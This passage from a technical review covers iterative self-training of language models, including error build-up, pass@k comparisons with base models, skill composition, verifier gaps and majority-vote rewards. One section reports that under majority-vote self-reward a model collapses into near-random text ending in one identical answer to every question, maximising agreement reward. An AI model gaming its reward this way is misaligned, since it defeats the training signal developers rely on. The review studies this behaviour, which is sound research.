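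The two results are compatible because they measure the change in the data differently. Kumar and colleagues limit how far any point moves, but not how many points move. In their example, the number of moving points keeps doubling, so the average distance per round grows exponentially. Every newly misclassified point has travelled 1.1 units, from 1 to −0.1, so the added error always equals the total average distance divided by 1.1. The error is therefore linear in distance, as Wang and colleagues' bound requires, but exponential in the number of rounds. That bound is linear in T only if Δ stays constant as T grows.

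The proof of the linear bound also makes a strong assumption, that the retrained classifier reproduces the old classifier's label on every sampled point. The proof's main step, that a classifier's loss changes by at most a constant times the distance the data move, holds for any fixed classifier, so a classifier that was never retrained would get at least as good a bound. The result therefore can't explain why retraining helps.

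Keeping each round's change small clearly helps in some cases. Kumar and colleagues gradually rotated images of handwritten digits by up to 60 degrees, and gradual self-training raised accuracy on the most rotated images from 32% to 88%. They then kept the same start and end but gradually replaced upright images with fully rotated ones. Each step was small in total variation, but the new images were rotated about 55 degrees more than the ones they replaced. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, no better than adapting in a single step, so keeping the change in probability small did not help when the new examples looked very different from the old ones.

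Stronger assumptions can limit the build-up of errors or prevent it. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the data stay the same across rounds, the loss grows at most linearly, to no more than T + 1 times its starting value. If each class forms a round Gaussian cloud whose centre moves slowly enough, a classifier that starts close to the best one reaches the best one exactly, given unlimited unlabelled data, because the shape of the data lets each round correct the previous round's error. Real data are rarely known to have this shape, and the classifier's own labels would not show that they lacked it.

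### Conditions for a finite total

The most direct way to get a finite total is to limit the model's distance from π0 itself in every round. A penalty on that distance does this if the reward is bounded, the penalty never weakens, and training gets close to the solution. Keeping human data in the training mix can set a different kind of limit. An exact pass/fail filter that never changes also gives a finite total of −ln p for each problem, if the model fits the kept outputs exactly.

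With a moving anchor, developers could limit the overall change by capping the largest log-ratio in each round and fixing the number of rounds in advance. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the steps have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay bounded. For example, if the total variation distance between successive models is 0.1 in the first round and halves every round, the overall distance can't exceed 0.2. Likewise, if the largest log-ratio halves every round, the overall log-ratio stays below twice the first round's value.

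Shrinking the KL limit each round doesn't guarantee an overall limit, even if the per-round limits have a finite sum. If the limit in round t is 0.02/t² nats, the limits add up to only 0.033 nats. But Pinsker's inequality gives total variation limits of 0.1/t, whose sum grows without bound. A model that moved as far as the KL limit allowed in the same direction every round could go from solving 5% of problems to solving half of them in fewer than 200 rounds. If the KL limit halved every round instead, the total variation bounds would add up to about 0.34. The total KL divergence could still be arbitrarily large, because the two-step problem with very rare events would remain.

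## Whether repeated rounds can leave the range of human data

In a strict sense, self-training can't lead a model to write anything it couldn't write before, because the filter only chooses among outputs the model has already produced. An output with zero probability under π0 never appears in a sample, so the filter can't keep it. If π1 fits the kept outputs exactly, it also gives that output zero probability, and so does every later model fitted the same way. The support can therefore shrink from round to round but not grow.

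In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) discuss a related argument from information theory. By the data-processing inequality, a model that learns only from its own outputs can't gain information it did not already contain. They suggest that such a model improves by making hidden knowledge easier to use, since models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Their argument doesn't cover loops with outside feedback, such as an answer key or a program checker, because each verdict can give the model new information.

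### From strict to effective support

The strict claim rules out almost nothing for language models, which give every string some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Random picking from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts to produce a particular 100-token solution.

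A more useful question is whether later rounds can bring correct answers into the effective support. Suppose π0 solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. The chance of getting at least one correct solution in 100 samples is 0.01%, so the filter almost certainly has nothing to keep.

Suppose the same round also trains the model on easier problems, and this raises its success rate on the hard problem to one in a hundred. The next 100 samples then have a 63% chance of including a correct solution, which training can reinforce directly. The 10,000-fold gain in the first round came entirely from generalisation from the easier problems, not from filtering samples of the hard one.

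This could happen, for example, when problems share steps. If a problem has five steps and π0 gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on single steps raised each success rate to 90%, the model would solve the whole problem 59% of the time. This assumes that a model that has learned the steps can also combine them, which isn't always the case.

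### Longer problems, one round at a time

The clearest demonstration comes from arithmetic. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the units came first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer than before, then trained on its own unfiltered answers along with the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. In a similar experiment, a model that started by copying strings of up to ten digits could copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

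This works only if a model trained on one length already gets most problems of the next length right. On harder tasks the model makes more mistakes, so its answers need to be filtered. When Lee and colleagues wrote the sums in the normal order and started from ten digits, performance collapsed within ten rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so they discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the batch. After 60 rounds, accuracy was above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

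For multiplication, five models were trained from different random starting points, and only answers that at least four of them agreed on were kept. The models averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, but 93.3% of the agreed answers were correct. With both this filter and the length filter, neither of which used the correct answers, models trained on numbers of up to five digits reached near-perfect accuracy in multiplying nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds.

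These models clearly left the range of their starting data. People helped by designing a schedule that raised the difficulty in small steps, and the procedure for adding 100-digit numbers is the same as for 16-digit ones.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found that generalisation can fill one gap in the training data and leave another open. They made training answers for hard problems by joining a model's answers to easier parts. For a long sum, a program split the numbers into blocks, had the model add each block separately and wrote the results side by side. This gives a wrong answer when a carry crosses from one block to the next, so a filter removed all such sums. The trained model could still solve them, perhaps because it had learned to carry within blocks.

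In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule for combining answers takes the longer of the two separate runs, which is four. A filter removed these cases too, and this time the model did not learn to handle them. Overall accuracy was high, but it was close to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. Shin and colleagues point out that the missing runs required answers that no combined label contained, and prove that more rounds of valid combination cannot supply such labels. This result is close to the strict claim about support, but it applies to the training labels, and the model can sometimes generalise beyond those.

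The results of repeated rounds also depend on how accurate the starting model is. In an experiment on finding routes through grids of connected rooms, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that began at 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

### The dispute over pass@k

Problems in competition mathematics and programming have no such obvious order of difficulty, and researchers disagree about whether training on them lets a model produce solutions it had almost no chance of producing before. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can also learn from failed attempts.

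Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with versions trained in this way, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

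They also trained a smaller Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it at several points on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
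| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve, but slightly shrank the set of problems it could solve at all. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. But a model trained on solutions from a stronger teacher beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

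The base model's tendencies seem to both help and hinder. Programs can improve at Go by exploring from scratch, but a text can continue in so many ways that most departures from what the base model would write are nonsense and earn no reward.

The main counterexample is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, resetting the anchor periodically. They reported gains at every number of attempts they tried, including on problems the base model had never solved. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), Strozzi calls *ProRL* the clearest evidence that training can create new ability.

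Wu and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote ProRL, then tested the ProRL models with far more attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four kinds of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 4 attempts | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tried | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0 | 0.1 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
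| Transforming rows of digits | 1.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 38.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |

ProRL kept a lead on the second and third puzzles, so its gains there may go beyond making better use of what the base model could already do. Across all 3,404 questions in the main benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. Chance accounts for some of both numbers. If two identical models each had a 50% chance of solving a question within the allowed attempts, exactly one of them would solve it half the time. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain more than three losses for every gain.

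Wu and colleagues prove that if training simply makes all correct answers to a problem more likely by the same factor, the expected pass@k can't fall for any k. The losses must therefore come from something this ideal update leaves out, such as having few samples or training on one problem changing how the model answers another.

In a blog post about *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, their paper on combining skills, Yuan, Chen and colleagues object that the pattern found by Yue and colleagues holds only for tasks that the base model already does well. The objection has some merit, because if a base model solves nearly every problem given enough attempts, a trained model has almost no room to do better. That could explain why the two models end up level, but not why the trained model so often ends up behind.

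### When a zero is really a zero

On the dice puzzles, the base model solved none of the problems with four attempts at each and all of them with 8,192. Someone who had stopped at four might have concluded that ProRL had learned to do something its base model could not. Strozzi criticizes claims that rest on a base model's score of zero for this reason. In experiments with small programs that transform strings, groups of tasks that appeared impossible with few samples turned out to be solvable, though rarely, and the base model overtook the self-trained one at 64 attempts per task.

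If a model fails all n independent attempts at a problem, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. That is 31% after eight failures, 2.3% after 128 and 0.037% after 8,192. No number of failures can show that the success rate is exactly zero. The two sides are in effect arguing about how rare a success must be before it stops counting as something the model can do.

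Some zeros come from how answers are marked. Wu and colleagues found that the base model often wrote its answers in a form the checker did not accept, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL, which had been trained on the same family of puzzles, usually got the format right. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and the checker to accept more formats. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the format could easily appear to have learned to solve the problem.

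A model given many attempts may reach the right answer by luck. The answers in the 2024 competition that Yue and colleagues used are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and in 8,192 attempts almost always. A base model's high score on this competition after that many attempts is therefore weak evidence that it can reason its way to the answers.

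Yue and colleagues tested whether lucky guesses could explain the result. They removed competition problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the base model still came out ahead with many attempts. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 grade-school word problems and for five of six competition problems, leaving out one unclear case. The base model also came out ahead with many attempts in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain the result as a whole, but these checks involved at most 1,024 attempts, so they don't show whether successes that appear only after 8,192 attempts are lucky.

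### Combining skills

For training on easier problems to help a model solve harder ones, the model has to combine what it has learned. Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings, so the model could not have already seen the answers. The model first learned to apply each function on its own. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply pairs of functions that it had never seen together. This ability carried over to longer chains of functions, and even to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate skills.

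In the blog version, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them, whereas training on even simple combinations did. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. After training on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

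*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that even training on combinations may not be enough. Its models solved chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved a model's performance on them if it had already seen worked two-part chains, but not if it had seen only single problems. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

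The disagreement may depend on whether a correct combination ever appears in the samples. Shin and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on chains of five string functions with a model that had learned only chains of one or two. It never produced a correct chain, even with twice the usual number of generated tokens, so it never received a reward. This left it in much the same position as the model that solves a problem once in a million attempts. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on a small number of answers that it had put together one step at a time. Only 77% of these answers were correct, but reinforcement learning then improved the model steadily.

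The gains can be large when combinations are within the model's reach. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on linked pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practice on separate skills improves combined tasks. It recommends training on problems with several steps rather than on isolated drills.

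Generalisation to new combinations is also uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Training carried over to larger sets of numbers and to arrangements of operations the model had not seen, but some arrangements remained difficult even when they needed no more levels of calculation than easier ones. Shin and colleagues saw a similar weakness when a model wrote chains of computer commands. It had learned every command individually, but its accuracy was 88% when all the commands in a chain had appeared in training chains and 46% when none had.

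Much of this evidence may not apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which learns only from successes. Yuan and colleagues found none of their effects when they used the same data for ordinary next-token training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compares reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning more directly, in a small artificial language where the researchers knew all of the model's earlier training data and could check every step it took. Reinforcement learning solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved at first and then levelled off. The models that learned to add ever longer numbers also used ordinary next-token training, but each round gave them slightly harder problems. A loop that reuses the same problems has no comparable way to extend its range.

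### New compared with what

Pass@k compares a trained model with its base model π0, not with the human data π0 learned from. Almost any page-long answer π0 writes is a string no person has written, so a model that training never took beyond π0's effective support could still produce solutions absent from the human data. A model could also go beyond π0 without going beyond people, who already know how to solve ProRL's graph-colouring puzzles.

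It also matters whether the problem is new or only the answer. A new answer to an old problem may use a method nobody has tried, or just reword a familiar solution. Some loops have the model invent its own problems, but even new problems may need only old methods, as with 100-digit sums.

Going beyond the whole human corpus is much harder than going beyond the examples for one task. But the corpus contains far more than any one person knows, so a proof that combined a technique from one field with a theorem from another could be new to everyone even if every part of it was already in print. A model might therefore go far beyond what people have written using only pieces they supplied, which is why the experiments on combining skills matter beyond puzzles.

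In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. No person had written a proof, so a system that began by learning from human text can produce results that are not in that text.

The proof is much weaker evidence about self-training in particular. A system like this may owe its success to what the base model learned from people, to later training, or to a very large search while it worked on the problem. To separate these, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and the same number of attempts. If it also found a proof, training would have reduced the compute needed to find one but would not have been necessary. If it failed, researchers would again have to decide how many attempts to allow, and each attempt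 at this problem could take a great deal of compute.

A checked proof can become training data. The next model may then need only a few attempts to produce a result that first took an enormous search, and later searches can start from there. This requires an exact checker, because there is no human solution to compare the proof with.

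## Whether gains compound or level off

A model that gets better at solving problems may also get better at producing and judging its own training data, so each round could make the next one more productive. Strozzi distinguishes two possible outcomes. In amplification, the trained model commonly gives answers that the base model could already reach with many samples, and the gains don't accelerate. In compounding, the gains accelerate, or the trained model solves more problems with its usual number of attempts than the base model does with very many.

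Accelerating gains alone are weak evidence of compounding. In the arithmetic example, a moving anchor raised the success rate from 5% to 58% in three rounds, with gains of 12, 19 and then 22 points, but the base model could probably have solved the same problem within a few dozen attempts. Slowing gains can also mislead, because no test score can exceed 100%. Comparing the trained model with the base model given many attempts is more informative, although the result depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

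Gains may compound to some extent. Sick and colleagues argue that a stronger model writes better problems for the next round, supplies more accurate training targets and accepts fewer wrong answers. A model that succeeds more often can also get more usable data from the same number of attempts. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for loops with this kind of feedback. The same feedback explains why gains level off, since further improvement adds hardly any data once nearly every attempt passes the filter.

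### The generation-verification gap

A model that judges its own answers can learn from them only if its judgements tell right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

J is the average score of a set of outputs, f is the model that writes them and g is the model that judges them. In their example, a model answers a word problem five times and gets it right three times. It then accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% across all five answers and 66.7% across the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. A model that fitted the accepted answers exactly would improve by that much.

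The gap can reach zero at any level of accuracy. If the judge accepts a share r of right answers and a share e of wrong ones, filtering changes an accuracy of a into

ar / [ar + (1 − a)e]

When r equals e, this equals a. A model that is wrong 30% of the time therefore cannot improve by training on answers accepted by a judge that passes its wrong answers at the same rate as its correct ones.

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. In the 7B model, it closed after one round when answers were judged by a quicker method, which used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". Part of the first round's accuracy gain in the 7B and 14B models came from learning to put answers in the required format. In the 7B model,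 pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest the model fails to recognise rare correct answers and so settles on wrong ones for some questions.

Another experiment helps to explain why the gap closes. When the largest Qwen-2 model acted as judge, filtering improved the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 24.9 points, the 7B model's by 11.5 and its own by 2.4. Better models make fewer mistakes, so there is less to filter out, and Song and colleagues think the remaining mistakes are also harder to detect. When the smallest model judged the largest one's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

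The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but didn't help the smaller ones. Checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but the smaller models apparently couldn't check grids reliably either.

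### Sharpening and coverage

Huang and colleagues' theory of sharpening describes the endpoint of a loop in which a model judges its own responses. The base model gives each response a score, called a self-reward, and a sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest score. In the version they analyse in most detail, the score is log π0(y|x), the log-probability of response y to prompt x under the base model, so the target is the base model's most likely complete response.

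This target is fixed before the first round. Recomputing the scores with the latest model would not move it, because ideal sharpening leaves the order of the responses unchanged. More rounds can bring the model closer to the target but can't improve the target. The loop amplifies what the base model can already do by reducing the search involved. The base model would need many samples to find its own highest-scoring response, while the sharpened model produces it straight away.

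The cost of getting there depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure as

C = average over problems of 1/π0(best response | problem)

If the best response has a probability of 10% on half the problems and 0.1% on the other half, C is (10 + 1,000)/2, or 505, and almost all of it comes from the poorly covered half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling from the base model and reading its probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can sometimes do better, so the bound does not apply to every kind of loop.

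The theory guarantees that the model will prefer its highest-scoring responses, but not that those responses are correct. Suppose a model gives 25% of its probability to one wrong solution and 15% to each of three different correct ones. Sharpening towards the most likely response would teach it the wrong solution, while sharpening towards the most common final answer would teach it the correct answer, because the three correct solutions total 45%.

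### Equations for the whole curve

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the course of improvement as well as its end. They track two kinds of uncertainty. Solver uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average negative log-probability of one sampled answer. Verifier uncertainty, Uᵥ, is the same quantity for the answer the model picks after scoring several samples. Lower values count as better. The gap between them drives both downwards:

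dUₛ/dt = −αE

dUᵥ/dt = −βE

E ≈ k(Uₛ − Uᵥ) − b

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants to be fitted. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

Uₛ(t) ≈ Uₛ(∞) + [αδ/(α − β)] · e^(−k(α−β)t)

Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − αδ/(α − β), where δ = Uₛ(0) − Uᵥ(0) − b/k

Suppose Uₛ starts at 10 and Uᵥ at 6, b/k is 1, and the solver improves four times as fast as the verifier. Then δ is 3, and improvement stops when Uₛ has fallen to 6 and Uᵥ to 5, leaving a gap of 1. If the verifier learned faster, so that the solver improved only twice as fast as it did, the solver would get further, with Uₛ falling to 4 and Uᵥ to 3.

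Gains level off in Sun and colleagues' model because they assume that α is larger than β, meaning that solving improves faster than judging. If the two rates were equal, the gap would never close and uncertainty would fall steadily. The same equations can also describe compounding gains. If judging improved faster than solving, the gap would widen and the gains would accelerate, at least until uncertainty approached zero.

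Over ten epochs with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the fitted curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on two sets of mathematics problems. This supports the shape of the curves more than the mechanism behind them, because a flexible curve that levels off will fit most smooth data that level off. Sun and colleagues present their mathematical model as a description of observed behaviour and did not derive it from how networks learn. A language model can also be confidently wrong, so low uncertainty doesn't guarantee accuracy, though accuracy did rise here, from 30.3% to 45.1% on the harder set of training problems.

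They also tested whether replacing some of the model's chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3 could raise the limit. For Llama 3.2 3B, this raised final accuracy on the harder set from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%, but it didn't help on the easier one. The theory predicts that the timing of the replacements hardly matters, but results for early and late replacement differed by up to 2.2 points, compared with an average gain of only 3.4.

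### Loops in which the model is the judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a judge can improve along with the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded them out of five. The researchers then used preference training to favour the highest-graded response over the lowest. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% after the human data to 15.4% after one self-graded round and 20.4% after two.

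The model's grades also came to agree better with human rankings, as the argument for compounding requires. But the model gained 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, so the gains did not accelerate, and two rounds are too few to show where they would end. The model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, which led Yuan and colleagues to conclude that the training mainly helped it use what it already knew. They expected the effect to level off.

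In mathematics, many self-judged loops use majority voting. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 answers per question. On two of the three training sets, majority voting matched the peak accuracy of training with true labels. On the hardest set, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

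After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains this by proving that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. That effect alone would still allow different answers to different questions. The single answer probably spreads because every question trains the same network, so a strategy that is rewarded on some questions carries over to the rest.

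Sharing a network also helps explain why majority voting works at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with batches of a practical size, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. The rest comes from other questions in the batch. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Label errors largely cancel out when they are unrelated. Randomly flipping up to 30% of true labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same proportion by a consistent rule ruined it. That rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right.

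Learning from some questions can correct the majority answer on others, so majority voting is more powerful than theories that treat each question separately imply. But Wilson and colleagues found that training with true labels still gave better final results, and they expect majority voting to fail where the same misconception affects many questions.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse by stopping training when accuracy fell on a small labelled set, or by training only on the easiest third of the problems. They also tried taking the majority labels from the base model once and keeping them fixed, which kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. That last result counts against compounding in this loop, because if the judge had been improving usefully along with the model, updated labels should have given higher accuracy than fixed ones.

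Such collapses are common, but they do not always damage a model's other abilities. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model tested except one specialised in mathematics eventually had problems with majority voting, and even that one collapsed when the reward was its own confidence. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a majority-vote collapse, models kept their scores on programming and general knowledge, and their reasoning stayed largely intact apart from the final answer. Collapse under a confidence reward lowered scores on the other tasks too.

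### Knights and Knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-judging with true labels more directly. The study, led by Google researchers, used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Every puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

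The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. In the basic setting, it counted a solution as right if at least 60% of the judgements were favourable and wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. Preference training then favoured the solutions the model had judged right. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the tests included puzzles with up to eight people. The table gives results in percent for Gemma 3 4B, which has four billion parameters.

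| Training | Accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 78.0 |
| One self-judged round | 40.7 | 77.4 |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1 | 78.8 |
| One round with true labels | 46.6 | – |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 53.2 | – |
| Two rounds with true labels, the second on harder puzzles | 53.3 | – |

The self-judged gains were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Moving on to puzzles with four or five people in the second round gave a score of 44.8%, slightly better than repeating the easy ones. The flat pass@32 scores fit the sharpening account, since training made the model more reliable without widening the range of puzzles it could solve in 32 attempts.

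The quality of the judge was the main reason accuracy stopped rising at 44%. After one self-judged round, a second on the same puzzles raised accuracy by 2.6 points, whereas a round with true labels raised it by 12.5, so the easy puzzles had not been used up. Base-model coverage was not the limit either, since the untrained model could already solve 78% of the puzzles in 32 attempts.

The judge improved with training. On 100 solutions, half of them correct, the original model accepted 26 correct ones and 21 wrong ones. After a round of training, it accepted 31 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, which raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 55% to 78%. Even so, the next round brought a much smaller gain than the first. Qi and colleagues see the correct solutions that the judge rejects as a bottleneck, because the model can't learn from them as good examples. The trained judge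 still rejected 19 of the 50 correct solutions.

Larger models did better when they could also revise their work. The model criticised a solution and rewrote it, and training favoured revisions the model judged correct over originals it judged wrong. One round took a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when training used true labels. The one-billion-parameter model gained nothing. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a single revision turned 27 of 100 solutions from wrong to right, but turned 12 from right to wrong.

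The near-tie at 12B is with just one round of training on true labels, and a second such round raised the 4B model's score by another 6.7 points. The near-tie may also not hold for other models and tasks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with self-judging, but to 30.6% with true labels. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B Gemma model on open-ended reasoning problems instead, three rounds raised its score on a standard mathematics test only from 75.8% to 78.3%.

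### A loop with an exact checker

Strozzi removed the judge's errors. The model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as turning full names into initials, and had to write a short program that performed it. Another program then tested the model's program on examples the model had not seen. The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to write such programs. Each round used new tasks and trained the model only on its own programs that passed.

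The table gives percentages of tasks solved. The gains are averages over four separate training runs, and the other figures come from one run.

| Measure | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@8, round 1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Gain in pass@8, round 2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| pass@8, starting model | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| pass@8, after two rounds | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| pass@64, starting model | 68.0 | 57.5 |
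| pass@64, after two rounds | 61.5 | 52.5 |

On average, the gains shrank on both sets of tasks. Repeating the training mattered because the original run alone could have been mistaken for evidence of acceleration. Its gain on hard tasks, averaged over six ways of splitting the examples, grew from 3.2 to 3.9 points. With 64 attempts, the starting model beat the trained one on both sets of tasks in all four runs, which is amplification by Strozzi's definition.

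Neither wrong labels nor repeated tasks can explain the slowdown here. Strozzi attributes it to shrinking headroom, meaning that fewer tasks remained that the starting model could solve only occasionally. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the easy tasks the first gain covered only about a third of the distance from 46% to the starting model's 68% at 64 attempts, yet the second gain was almost three-quarters smaller. Lost variety probably contributed. Going from 8 attempts to 64 added 22 points for the starting model but only 8.5 for the trained one, even though the training data had become more varied. The average number of different correct programs per solved task had risen from 2.8 to 4.1.

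Strozzi also proposes a firmer limit. On about 11% of tasks, the starting model's 64 attempts included a program that fitted the two visible examples, but none that worked on the others. Strozzi concludes that no amount of selection or self-training from this model could solve these tasks. Sixty-four failures can't establish that, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6% per attempt, and practice on related tasks could raise even a lower rate.

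The experiment used one small model, one kind of task and two rounds, so it can't rule out compounding elsewhere. Strozzi acknowledges that the hard-task score was still rising when training stopped, and that a loop that trains only on successes can't reward exploration. *ProRL*, the strongest opposing evidence, used reinforcement learning over far more steps.

### Running out of useful problems

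Even with reliable answers, a loop can run out of problems the model can still learn from. *Better, Faster* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions for five rounds. Accuracy under STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, much as ReST-EM's programming scores had fallen in its second round. The paper suggests that the models overfitted to easy questions. A version that gave difficult questions more weight improved in all five rounds, though by less each time.

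More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of self-judged training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000, the gains tapered off, and scores on two of their tests fell slightly. They blame repetition and the judge's mistakes, which a larger batch reproduces.

Harder problems can keep a model improving over repeated rounds, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments on adding and copying. Their copying model gained roughly one digit per round, a pace set by the researchers' schedule. It got far beyond its starting range without speeding up, so the two signs of compounding in Strozzi's definition don't always appear together.

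## Self-play in games and language

A program that learns a two-player game by playing against itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves, so nobody has to write harder problems for the next round. The rules of the game determine who won. In Go, programs trained this way have started with random moves and become much stronger than the best human players.

### Expert iteration

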